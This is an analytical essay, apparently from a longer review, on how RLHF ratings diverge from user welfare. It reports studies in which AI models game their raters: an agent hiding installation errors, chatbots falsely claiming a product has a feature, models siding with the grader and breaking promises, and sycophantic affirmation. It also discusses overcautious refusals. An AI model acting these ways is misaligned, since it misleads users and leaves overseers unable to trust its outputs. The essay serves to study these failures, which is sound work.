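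*Fairness violations elicit greater punishment on behalf of another than for oneself* (FeldmanHall et al., 2014) found that victims preferred to compensate themselves and leave the other player alone, even when punishing him was free. People who decided on behalf of a victim switched to the most punitive option. Feldman Hall and Sokol-Hessner (2014) concluded that juries and judges may not want what victims want. If both players' money counts equally, the punitive choice, which reverses the split, is also worse overall, because it leaves the pair with $10, while compensation leaves them with $18.

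Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019), in *Why we don't always punish*, found much less difference between the two roles. In their first experiment, 150 people chose between punishing and compensating, sometimes as the victim and sometimes as an observer. As the compensation on offer rose, victims became far less likely to punish, and observers showed a similar pattern. Deciding in both roles may have encouraged people to be consistent. But in another experiment, separate groups read about 29 crimes as the victim or as an outsider, and both groups wanted more compensation and more punishment as the crimes got worse.

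Observers may have a reason to punish that victims lack. In a further experiment, Heffner and FeldmanHall asked people to pick partners for a game that depended on trust. They picked people who had accepted an unfair offer to themselves 73% of the time, but people who had accepted one on someone else's behalf only 45% of the time. They also placed more trust in observers who punished than in victims who punished. They most often picked people who had compensated, about 80% of the time for both roles. An observer who wants to look good therefore has to do something about an unfair offer, but does not have to punish.

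### Why the experiments disagree about punishment

*An exploration of third parties' preference for compensation over punishment* (van Doorn, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2018) found in six experiments with 1,355 participants that observers preferred to compensate victims rather than punish offenders. In a typical scenario, Mark divides $100, keeps $80 and gives Rick $20. The observer has an imaginary $50 and can keep it or spend any part of it. Each dollar spent either adds $3 to Rick's money or takes $3 from Mark's.

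In *Punish the Perpetrator or Compensate the Victim?* (2017), Liu, Li and colleagues used a similar set-up with students in Shanghai and small real payments. The two players sometimes shared a gain, as Mark and Rick do, and sometimes a loss.

| Situation | Compensated | Punished | Kept the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Doorn and colleagues: one unfair division | 31% | 7% | 61% |
| The same player had been unfair repeatedly | 39% | 20% | 41% |
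| A dollar did three times as much when spent on punishment | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Observers could not compensate | n/a | 16% | 84% |
| Liu and colleagues: unfair sharing of a gain | 16% | 73% | 11% |
| Unfair sharing of a loss | 69% | 24% | 8% |

The results differ partly because the experiments gave observers different options. Reversing the split in the Justice Game punishes the offender and also gives the victim $9, while punishing Mark still leaves Rick with $20. An observer who cares most about the victim, and then about giving the offender what he deserves, would reverse the split in the first game and compensate Rick in the second. So an observer with the same values can look punitive in one experiment and merciful in the other.

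The options observers are given also affect how much they appear to punish. *Do humans really punish altruistically* points out that if observers can only punish or do nothing, any careless response adds to the apparent amount of punishment. In van Doorn and colleagues' fifth experiment, 16% of observers punished when they could not compensate, compared with 4% when they could. Without the option to compensate Rick, most of those who would have done so seem to have kept their money rather than punish Mark. Some compensation may also be generosity, because 23% of observers gave money to a player who had received a fair half.

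Cost might also explain why the results differ. Van Doorn and colleagues note that observers have tended to favour punishment when they only had to mark a scale, and compensation when they had to spend money. But Liu and colleagues' students did have to spend money, and 73% of them punished unfair sharing of a gain. Liu and colleagues attribute the switch to compensation when a loss was shared partly to sympathy for the victim. Sympathy does not explain why the students were so much more punitive than van Doorn and colleagues' participants, since both groups were responding to a gain. That difference could be due to the real payments, the many repeated rounds or the country.

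### What annotators might do

Participants in these experiments divided money or limited other people's choices. They did not rate a chatbot's answers, so the following predictions about annotators are inferences.

The first case is advice. A nurse has saved €6,000, wants to spend it on six months of travel, and asks a chatbot for a budget. One answer gives her the budget, and the other urges her to put half the money into a pension. Ambuehl and colleagues' results suggest that annotators who save a lot themselves will prefer the second answer, even if they would not stop her from travelling. Some of them, but not all, should change their minds if they learn that she has thought about the pension and is happy to do without it. If 70% still prefer the pension answer, reinforcement learning at the penalty strength used earlier can lead the chatbot to urge the pension about 99 times in 100,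 however many of its users resemble the nurse.

Bartling and colleagues' results suggest that many annotators would probably prefer a third answer, which gives her the budget, mentions how the trip will affect her pension and leaves the decision to her, but they can only choose it if the developer shows it to them.

A refusal resembles the removal of an option, although the user can usually look elsewhere. Most annotators will therefore probably prefer help with a warning to a refusal, especially if the user clearly understands the risk. If they can choose only between a refusal and help without a warning, some will choose the refusal because they wanted the warning. The developer would then overestimate how much people want the chatbot to refuse. Grossmann's results suggest a further bias towards caution. An annotator who fasts every week might still choose "ask your doctor" for a healthy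 user who wants to try fasting, because nobody will blame her for that choice.

The evidence on punishment predicts less clearly how annotators will rate moral comment. Suppose a man's neighbour borrowed his bicycle and bent the wheel. One answer helps him ask for the £60 repair cost, and the other also suggests telling the whole building what happened. Both should get him the £60, and the annotator gives up nothing by rating them, so this case is closer to the Justice Game than to Mark and Rick. FeldmanHall and colleagues' results suggest that annotators would like the public shaming more than the man does, while Heffner and FeldmanHall's suggest little difference. If the second answer offered the shaming instead of the £60, van Doorn and colleagues' results suggest that most annotators would choose the money.

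Sometimes the user is the one who did wrong, as when she left the angry note on her flatmate's door. Annotators who want punishment more than victims do would then reward a chatbot for scolding the user, even if the flatmate would be content with an apology.

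## What does training teach an AI system when the rater cannot see the consequences?

An annotator who rates the advice about the dishes never finds out whether the flatmates reconciled, so they have to guess. A single wrong guess does little harm, but training samples many outputs and makes the highest-scoring ones more common, including those that score well only because raters misjudge them.

### How training finds a rater's mistakes

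Suppose that a chatbot could answer a question in 1,000 ways and starts out equally likely to give any of them. 899 of the answers are useless (worth 0 to the user), 100 are good (worth 3), and raters score all of these correctly. The remaining answer sounds excellent but relies on an invented fact. Raters give it 4, but it is worth −2 because acting on it would leave the user worse off. The average rating error is 6/1,000 = 0.006, so a developer who checked a random sample of the ratings would probably find no errors.

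The developer now trains the chatbot with the penalty β described earlier. Each answer's probability becomes proportional to exp(rating/β), so ratings have more influence when β is smaller.

| Penalty | Chance of the misleading answer | Average rating | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 6.7% | 3.01 | 2.60 |
| β = 0.2 | 59.7% | 3.60 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.1 | 99.5% | 4.00 | −1.98 |

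A little training helps, because it mostly moves the chatbot from useless answers to good ones. With more training, the average rating keeps rising, but the benefit to users disappears and the chatbot then starts to harm them. A developer who watched only the ratings would mistake this for steady progress. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

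Overrating a bad answer is much more dangerous than many other rating errors, even if raters rarely do it. If raters undervalue one of 100 good answers, for example, the chatbot can still give one of the other 99.

Real mistakes also tend to follow patterns, which makes them easier for a model to learn than one odd answer in a thousand. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the examples of an authoritative tone and neat formatting, which a model can learn to produce because they consistently won approval during training.

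In a well-known case from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on simulated robots, a system was supposed to grasp a ball with a robot hand, and people judged its attempts on video. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the evaluators sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. The evaluators knew what a grasp was and wanted one, but their limited view led them to reward something else.

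### When the rater sees only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into mathematics. Their model works as follows:

1. An AI system does something, and a sequence of events s follows. Its true value, by the rater's own standards, is G(s).
2. The rater sees only part of s, such as a log file or a final answer.
3. The rater considers which sequences could have produced what is visible, gives each a probability, and rates the output by the average value of those sequences. This average is G_obs(s).
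4. Standard RLHF treats the rater as having seen everything, so it trains the system to maximise the average of G_obs instead of the average of G.

For any sequence, the rater either overestimates its value by G_obs − G or underestimates it by G − G_obs. Averaged over everything the system does, therefore,

rating = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a system with one that behaves in the truly best way:

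- In deceptive inflation, the system gets higher ratings than the best behaviour would, and raters overestimate it more. It looks better than it is.
- In overjustification, raters underestimate the system less than they would underestimate the best behaviour, but the true value of what it does is lower. It spends effort on looking good that would have been better spent on the task.

Assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater, Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur whenever training settles on behaviour that isn't truly the best and the best behaviour would not have earned the top rating. By the equation, if the system's behaviour is rated higher than the best behaviour but has lower true value, it must involve more overestimation or less underestimation than the best behaviour does. The definition of deceptive inflation does not mention intentions,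 so a system can meet it without planning to deceive anyone.

One of their examples shows both failures. An AI agent has installed a graphics driver on someone's computer, which is worth 1. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a piece of software that needs the driver. Success adds 10 and an ordinary failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages. A failure hidden this way subtracts 6, because the user would rather know. The four totals are 1 for stopping, 11 for success, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one.

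The rater sees only the log. After a hidden failure, the log lists the driver and nothing else, just as it would if the agent had stopped. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success, and a rater who sees such a log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or that the installation failed. The rater values the log at ½(1) + ½(−5) = −2. Installing with hidden errors then receives an average rating of ½(11) + ½(−2) = 4.5, although its true value is ½(11) + ½(−5) = 3.

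The next table also covers a harder installation, with a 10% chance of success and a rater who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure.

| | Stop | Install with errors visible | Install with errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success: true value | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 50% chance of success: rating | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% chance of success: true value | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| 10% chance of success: rating | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

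When an attempt to install CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the agent should try it and leave any errors visible. Training instead teaches the agent to hide the errors, which is called deceptive inflation. When the chance of success is 10%, the agent should stop. But stopping looks to the rater like hiding a failure, so training teaches the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail visibly. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers the user's reward by 3.5.

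In the 50% case, a rater will favour the open attempt if they are suspicious enough to put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6. In the 10% case, no level of suspicion is enough. Trying with hidden errors looks exactly like stopping if the attempt fails and better than stopping if it succeeds, so stopping never earns the highest rating.

A developer who knew what the rater believed could allow for it when interpreting the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations with artificial raters. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The corrected method found the best behaviour in three, once by luck according to the researchers, and failed in the 50% case above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings can't show whether the rater values one kind of success more than the other. A reward function that gives more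 reward for success with errors hidden would fit the ratings perfectly and still teach the agent to hide errors, and collecting more ratings of the same logs would not rule it out.

Later theoretical work has looked for more realistic ways to describe what raters believe. Lang and Forré point out that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, rather than assigning probabilities to every possible sequence of events. If the developer knew that a rater believed the hand was holding the ball, the developer could conclude that the rater likes grasping and reward real grasps from then on. Finding out what raters believe is difficult. Lang and Forré suggest adapting a large AI model to represent those beliefs, but they have not tested the idea.

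An AI system can also have a limited view, since a chatbot can't directly observe a user's goals or mood. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) bounds the resulting error in the learned reward. Collecting more comparisons reduces the part of that error caused by limited data, but not the part caused by the system's wrong model of what it can't observe.

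### Approval without correctness

Raters can also miss things because they have too little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model affects raters who are short of time. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it. Participants earned more for correct verdicts. Each model answered 250 questions per task, before and after RLHF.

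| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

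The share of correct outputs hardly changed after training, but the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

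Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems that weaken these results as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They describe the problems in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, the model could learn to be persuasive but had no way to learn to be correct. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left out the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases.

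Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the reading experiment that used the general reward model. This time they gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When they kept the other changes but again hid the story from the reward model and cut it short for the model in training, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human participants or rerun the programming task, where they had found milder problems of the same kind.

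The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators can't check everything either. If so, the study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests: it shows what training can do when the source of reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones, which is an extreme case of partial observation. It is weak evidence about how often training has the same effect when a reward model can check an answer against its source. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

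In the flatmates' quarrel, the information that would show which answer is better does not exist yet when the annotator rates the answers, so more time or the full conversation would not supply it.

### Ratings given with hindsight

The obvious remedy is to wait and ask people for a rating once they know how things turned out. But waiting is slow, and it would be wrong to let people act on bad advice just to collect data. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the outcome instead. The rater sees the conversation, then what the user did, then a simulated result, and only then gives a rating. (RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

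Their argument for the method distinguishes two quantities:

- The foresight value of a conversation is how well the user can expect things to go according to the rater's beliefs after reading or having the conversation.
- The hindsight value is how well the user can expect things to go according to a simulator that has not read the conversation. The simulator knows what the user decided to do, but not what the chatbot said about it.

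A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by raising the user's expectations. Suppose a man wants a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely tells him that a £400 set has it. If he rates the chatbot straight away, he will rate it highly because he expects to get what he wanted. If he rates it in hindsight, he first learns that the set is not 8K. The chatbot could still talk him into buying the set, but it could not change what he found when he switched it on, so it would gain nothing by raising false hopes.

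Liang and colleagues tested this in three simulated settings, in which a chatbot helped a customer to choose a product from a shop, a restaurant or an online course. Each time there were three options, and each option had a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the list of features, which sometimes had gaps, while the customer had to ask. The researchers then calculated the customer's utility:

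- 0 if the customer chose nothing.
- −1 if the chosen option did not meet the customer's requirement.
- Otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

If the cheapest 8K television costs £400, for example, a customer who buys an 8K set for £500 gets 400/500 = 0.8.

In the shopping setting, the researchers trained a small open model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate ratings. Satisfaction rose steadily, but utility fell below zero, a worse result than if no customer had bought anything. The trained chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions was suitable. The restaurant and course settings gave similar results with another small model, Llama-3-8B.

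Most of the ratings in this research, including those used for training, came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which also played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The curves of rising satisfaction and falling utility therefore show how one model responds to another model's claims. Human shoppers might be more or less suspicious of those claims.

Liang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked a chatbot a few fixed questions about the products, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

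| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The most telling result, in the first row, is that people were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots, even though one left the average customer worse off than if they had bought nothing. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, a person's first rating did not correlate significantly with the utility they got. A developer who had collected only first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

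However, nobody in the study wanted an 8K television or paid for one, so the study is better evidence of whether people can tell when a chatbot is misleading them than of how much they mind. Non-buyers also received no new information before their second rating, so they would have had no new reason to mark down a chatbot that talked them out of an excellent purchase. Training on hindsight ratings of this kind could therefore make a chatbot too cautious.

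In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same research group tested what the chatbots had learned from immediate ratings by varying the information given about the cheapest product in each shopping scenario. When the list did not specify whether the product had the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the list showed that the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

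The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. These estimates changed much less than the model's claims did. Training on satisfaction seems to have made the model less likely to report what it had read, without making its beliefs much less accurate. Giving such a chatbot better information about the products would therefore not fix the problem, because it would not make the chatbot pass that information on.

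### What a simulation can miss

One objection to hindsight ratings is that the simulated outcomes may be wrong. Liang and colleagues reply that errors in the simulation do not depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot has no incentive to create or exploit them by misleading the customer. They argue that this holds even when the simulator is the chatbot's own model of the world, as long as the simulator does not see the conversation.

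This is a good reply to the worry about deception, but it does not deal with the simulator's own errors. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand of television will break within a month, raters will mark down every conversation that ends with a customer buying that brand, and the chatbot will learn to steer people towards other brands. The method allows the chatbot to gain reward by influencing what customers do in this way, even though they may be worse off. Training will teach the chatbot to exploit the simulator's mistakes about actions, just as it teaches it to exploit raters' mistakes about answers. Television features are easy to simulate accurately because they are in a table, but a simulator has no such table for the flatmate's feelings.

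Long-run effects are a harder problem because a simulation has to stop somewhere, and the rater doesn't see what would have happened next. If it stopped on the evening the woman delivers her firm message, it might show the flatmate sulkily washing the dishes, which would confirm her mistaken forecast. If it ran for a month, it might show the two of them no longer speaking. Her rating would therefore depend on how long the developer chose to run the simulation.

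Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not capture a multi-stage process, and propose simulations that adapt to the situation. Another approach is to follow up with real people. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that one-off ratings can mislead when consequences are delayed or when people need to follow the advice before they can judge it, and calls for methods that account for when a judgment was made. Following up would avoid the simulator's errors, but a bad answer would already have caused harm by the time anyone reported it.

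In the earlier rating breakdown, hindsight mainly corrects E_i, the rater's beliefs about what will follow. In the invented figures for the quarrel, correcting those beliefs was enough to reverse the woman's preference. But an annotator who learns that the flatmates stopped speaking may still misjudge how bad that was for them, or think that the flatmate deserved it. Hindsight narrows the gap between what a person approves of and what is good for them when that gap comes from a wrong forecast, but it doesn't change differences in values.

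### Models that side with the grader

So far, training has produced bad behaviour by rewarding it, whether or not the AI system knows that someone is rating it. A more capable system may act on beliefs about its grader, the person or program that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it does what it believes the grader rewards.

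Reward-seeking is difficult to detect, because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what the developer intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Telling the model that the two disagree does not work well either, since it may not believe this or may recognise a test. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training:

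1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents according to which the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

If a model is guided by the grader's preferences, the two copies should behave differently, each according to what it believes the grader prefers. The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

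One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. Early in the run, the model broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues found the same general tendency in 14 coding tests involving disagreements over style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. Their behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, so the later versions were not simply better at absorbing whatever the documents contained.

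The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the tested versions of o3 were not the ones the public used. The grader in the documents about honesty was also automated and checked whether a task was complete, whereas a human rater chooses between two pieces of advice. A model trained on human ratings could come to treat its raters the same way, but this is an inference, although a natural one.

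Even accurate ratings would not be enough to ensure that a chatbot learns to try to give good advice. Suppose that one chatbot tries to give good advice and another tries to earn high ratings, and that raters judge every answer in training correctly. Both chatbots give the same answers and receive the same rewards, so training does not favour the one that tries to give good advice. They will behave differently only later, when ratings are wrong or nobody is rating.

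Ratings that are accurate on average offer little reassurance either. In the example with 1,000 answers, training could reinforce the misleading answer only after the chatbot had happened to give it. A chatbot that could predict its raters' judgments could work out which answer would fool them and give it the first time, even on a subject that never came up in training. Tests of the chatbot's behaviour might not reveal this, because the chatbot could also give whatever answers the test's grader would rate highly. If a developer caught the behaviour and trained against it, the chatbot might learn only that graders penalise the behaviour in similar situations.

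Hindsight ratings would give such a chatbot a better target, but it would still be trying to get a high rating. It might give careless advice about pensions, because nobody will rate that advice thirty years later, even if it is careful about televisions, where buyers soon find out whether a set is 8K.

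## Does the gap close when the user gives the rating?

Users could rate their own conversations instead of leaving the ratings to annotators. The woman with the untidy flatmate knows which answer she wants, and she has to live with the result. Using her rating removes the gap between a spectator's approval and the user's preference, but what she wants can still differ from what is good for her.

Much of the research on sycophancy, in which chatbots agree with, flatter or validate their users more than they should, only measures how often it happens. Some studies also ask people to rate replies addressed to them, and compare those ratings with some measure of how the replies affected them. These studies are mainly evidence about this remaining gap. If users like flattery that harms them, that is evidence against stakeholders' ratings. It does not show that spectators rate badly, and several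 of these studies use the consensus of uninvolved people as the better standard.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on three sets of messages. An AI judge picked out the replies that explicitly affirmed or criticised what the user had done or planned to do, and the researchers calculated the share of these replies that were affirming.

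On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers affirmed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models affirmed the acts 47% of the time. The remaining 2,000 messages came from r/AmITheAsshole, an online forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The models affirmed the writer in 51% of the cases where the forum had blamed the writer.

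The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. The 49% matches the average of the three results, so it seems to be in percentage points rather than a relative increase.

Cheng and colleagues used only forum posts where voters had blamed the writer, so the human affirmation rate was 0% by design. A model that answered at random would also have affirmed about half of the writers. The 51% rate therefore shows that models often affirm people whom voters consider clearly at fault, but it doesn't by itself show that models favour the user. The advice requests are better evidence of that, because human advisers affirmed some of those people and criticised others.

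The forum's voters are spectators who have heard only the writer's side. That makes their verdict more convincing in one respect when they blame the writer, who had every chance to tell the story favourably. But they were voting on who behaved badly, not on what advice would leave the writer better off.

The biologist Shaoshuai Meng raised a related objection in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). The letter's main point, as quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), is that people flatter each other too, so highly rated online comments and expert advice may be stricter than ordinary conversation. Cheng and colleagues agree in their reply that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They chose judges with no personal stake because users often expect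 AI to be neutral. Paid online workers gave verdicts similar to the forum's, and the researchers leave open whether friends would have been more or less affirming.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also say that they use human responses to describe how common sycophancy is, not to define ideal behaviour. Meng's objection therefore makes it harder to say how much affirmation is too much, but it matters less for the rest of the study, which compares the effects of two kinds of reply.

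### What affirmation does to someone in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels adapted from the forum. They didn't know how the forum had voted. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. One of these two also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

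In the third experiment, participants spent eight turns talking to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers made the chatbot either affirming or critical, and the affirming version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading products did. The table shows the difference affirmation made on scales from 1 to 7, with the percentage change in brackets where most informative.

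| Effect of an affirming reply | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (62%) | +1.55 (43%) | +1.03 (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (28%) | −1.04 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to consult the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the affirming adviser more. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may explain part of the difference.

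People often described the affirming chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The affirmation also had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser was objective. People rated a reply lower when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much, so a user can be somewhat sceptical of chatbots and still become surer that the quarrel was the other person's fault.

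These results are weaker evidence about welfare than about judgment, partly because the study had no neutral group. The researchers compared affirmation only with criticism because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect came from flattery making people more confident and how much came from criticism making them less confident.

Nobody established who was at fault in participants' own quarrels, either. Suppose a woman had finally told her brother to stop borrowing money. The critical chatbot might have made her feel guilty. If she had talked to the affirming one instead and been reluctant to apologise, the study would have counted her reluctance as a bad effect of flattery. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem if the forum was right about who was at fault, but participants had no real relationship at risk in them.

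The experiments also measured only what people said and intended, not whether they later apologised or whether those who did were happier for it. An apology probably does help in most everyday quarrels, but that is an assumption the experiments did not test.

Participants who only imagined being the user in a quarrel liked affirmation at least as much as people discussing their own lives. Developers sometimes ask annotators to put themselves in the user's place, which might give them the user's taste for affirmation without the user's knowledge of the situation. Annotators who judge from outside, as the forum's voters did, may be less drawn to affirmation.

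### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down on Claude

Ratings from a product in everyday use show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could give users false beliefs or lead them to judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. In one group of such conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

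Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across subject areas, so more generous ratings of personal conversations don't fully explain it.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. Users who had come to hold false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but ratings were well below average when a conversation had distorted users' value judgments or actions. Some users in the second group had sent a message that Claude wrote, then returned to the chat and said things like "it wasn't me".

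This difference makes sense if people mark a conversation down only once they notice the harm. Someone who regrets a message knows something went wrong, while someone who has adopted a false belief thinks they have learned something. But the method also partly explains the low ratings, because the researchers could recognise distorted judgments and actions mainly when users expressed regret, and people who express regret are likely to click thumbs-down. In their main sample of 1.5 million conversations, they found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, so the low rating for that group comes from the feedback data alone.

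Conversations with the potential for harm can get high ratings overall even if the ones that led to actual harm get low ratings. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of all rated conversations get a thumbs-up, and that 1,000 users ask Claude to write a delicate personal message. Of these, 100 regret sending it and tell Claude so, and 30 of them still click thumbs-up. The other 900 say nothing more, and 720 of them click thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rate is 75% for the whole group, which is above average, but 30% for the users who reported regret. The developer cannot tell how many of the other 900 damaged a friendship by sending the message and never connected the damage to the chatbot.

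Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A man who finds condolence letters agonising might ask Claude to write one, send it unchanged, and never regret it. If welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, and he understood what he was giving up, his thumbs-up accurately reflected his welfare. On an objective-list account that counts expressing oneself to friends as a good, he may have lost something even though he is content. The data do not show how many users are like him, though those who had regrets evidently are not.

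This evidence has other limits. A thumbs-up applies to a whole conversation, and the researchers don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer. Many people never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Severe cases were also rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in the main sample.

### What happens when clicks enter the reward

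A developer doesn't have to train on users' raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 messages meant to elicit answers that take over a user's judgment, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and selected the answer the reward model scored highest. Selecting from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering answers.

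The reward model therefore neither favored nor penalized such answers, although users apparently liked them. The AI judge that classified the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect. Training on this reward model would leave the chatbot's existing habits largely unchanged.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it flattered people excessively. According to OpenAI's explanation, cited in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

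A small calculation shows how sensitive a chatbot can be to such a change. Suppose the developer mixes two rewards:

r(y) = (1 − k) · main(y) + k · clicks(y)

Here k is the weight on users' clicks. If the main reward favours the critical answer about the dishes by 1 point and the clicks favour the affirming answer by 3, the affirming answer's overall lead is 3k − (1 − k) = 4k − 1. In the next table, the two answers start out equally likely and the developer trains with the penalty used earlier, β = 0.2.

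| Weight on clicks | Lead of the affirming answer | Chance that the chatbot affirms her |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | 5% |
| 20% | −0.2 | 27% |
| 30% | +0.2 | 73% |
| 40% | +0.6 | 95% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why adding a modest amount of user feedback could produce a very different chatbot. They also show that user feedback doesn't have to cause sycophancy if other signals are strong enough to counter it.

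OpenAI gave this explanation after the failure, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same model trained with and without the clicks. Still, OpenAI had good reason to want user feedback to work, and it identified that feedback as part of the problem. The case also suggests that replacing annotators with users is not a simple improvement, since a signal other than users' clicks had been restraining the flattery.

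### When users can't tell the difference

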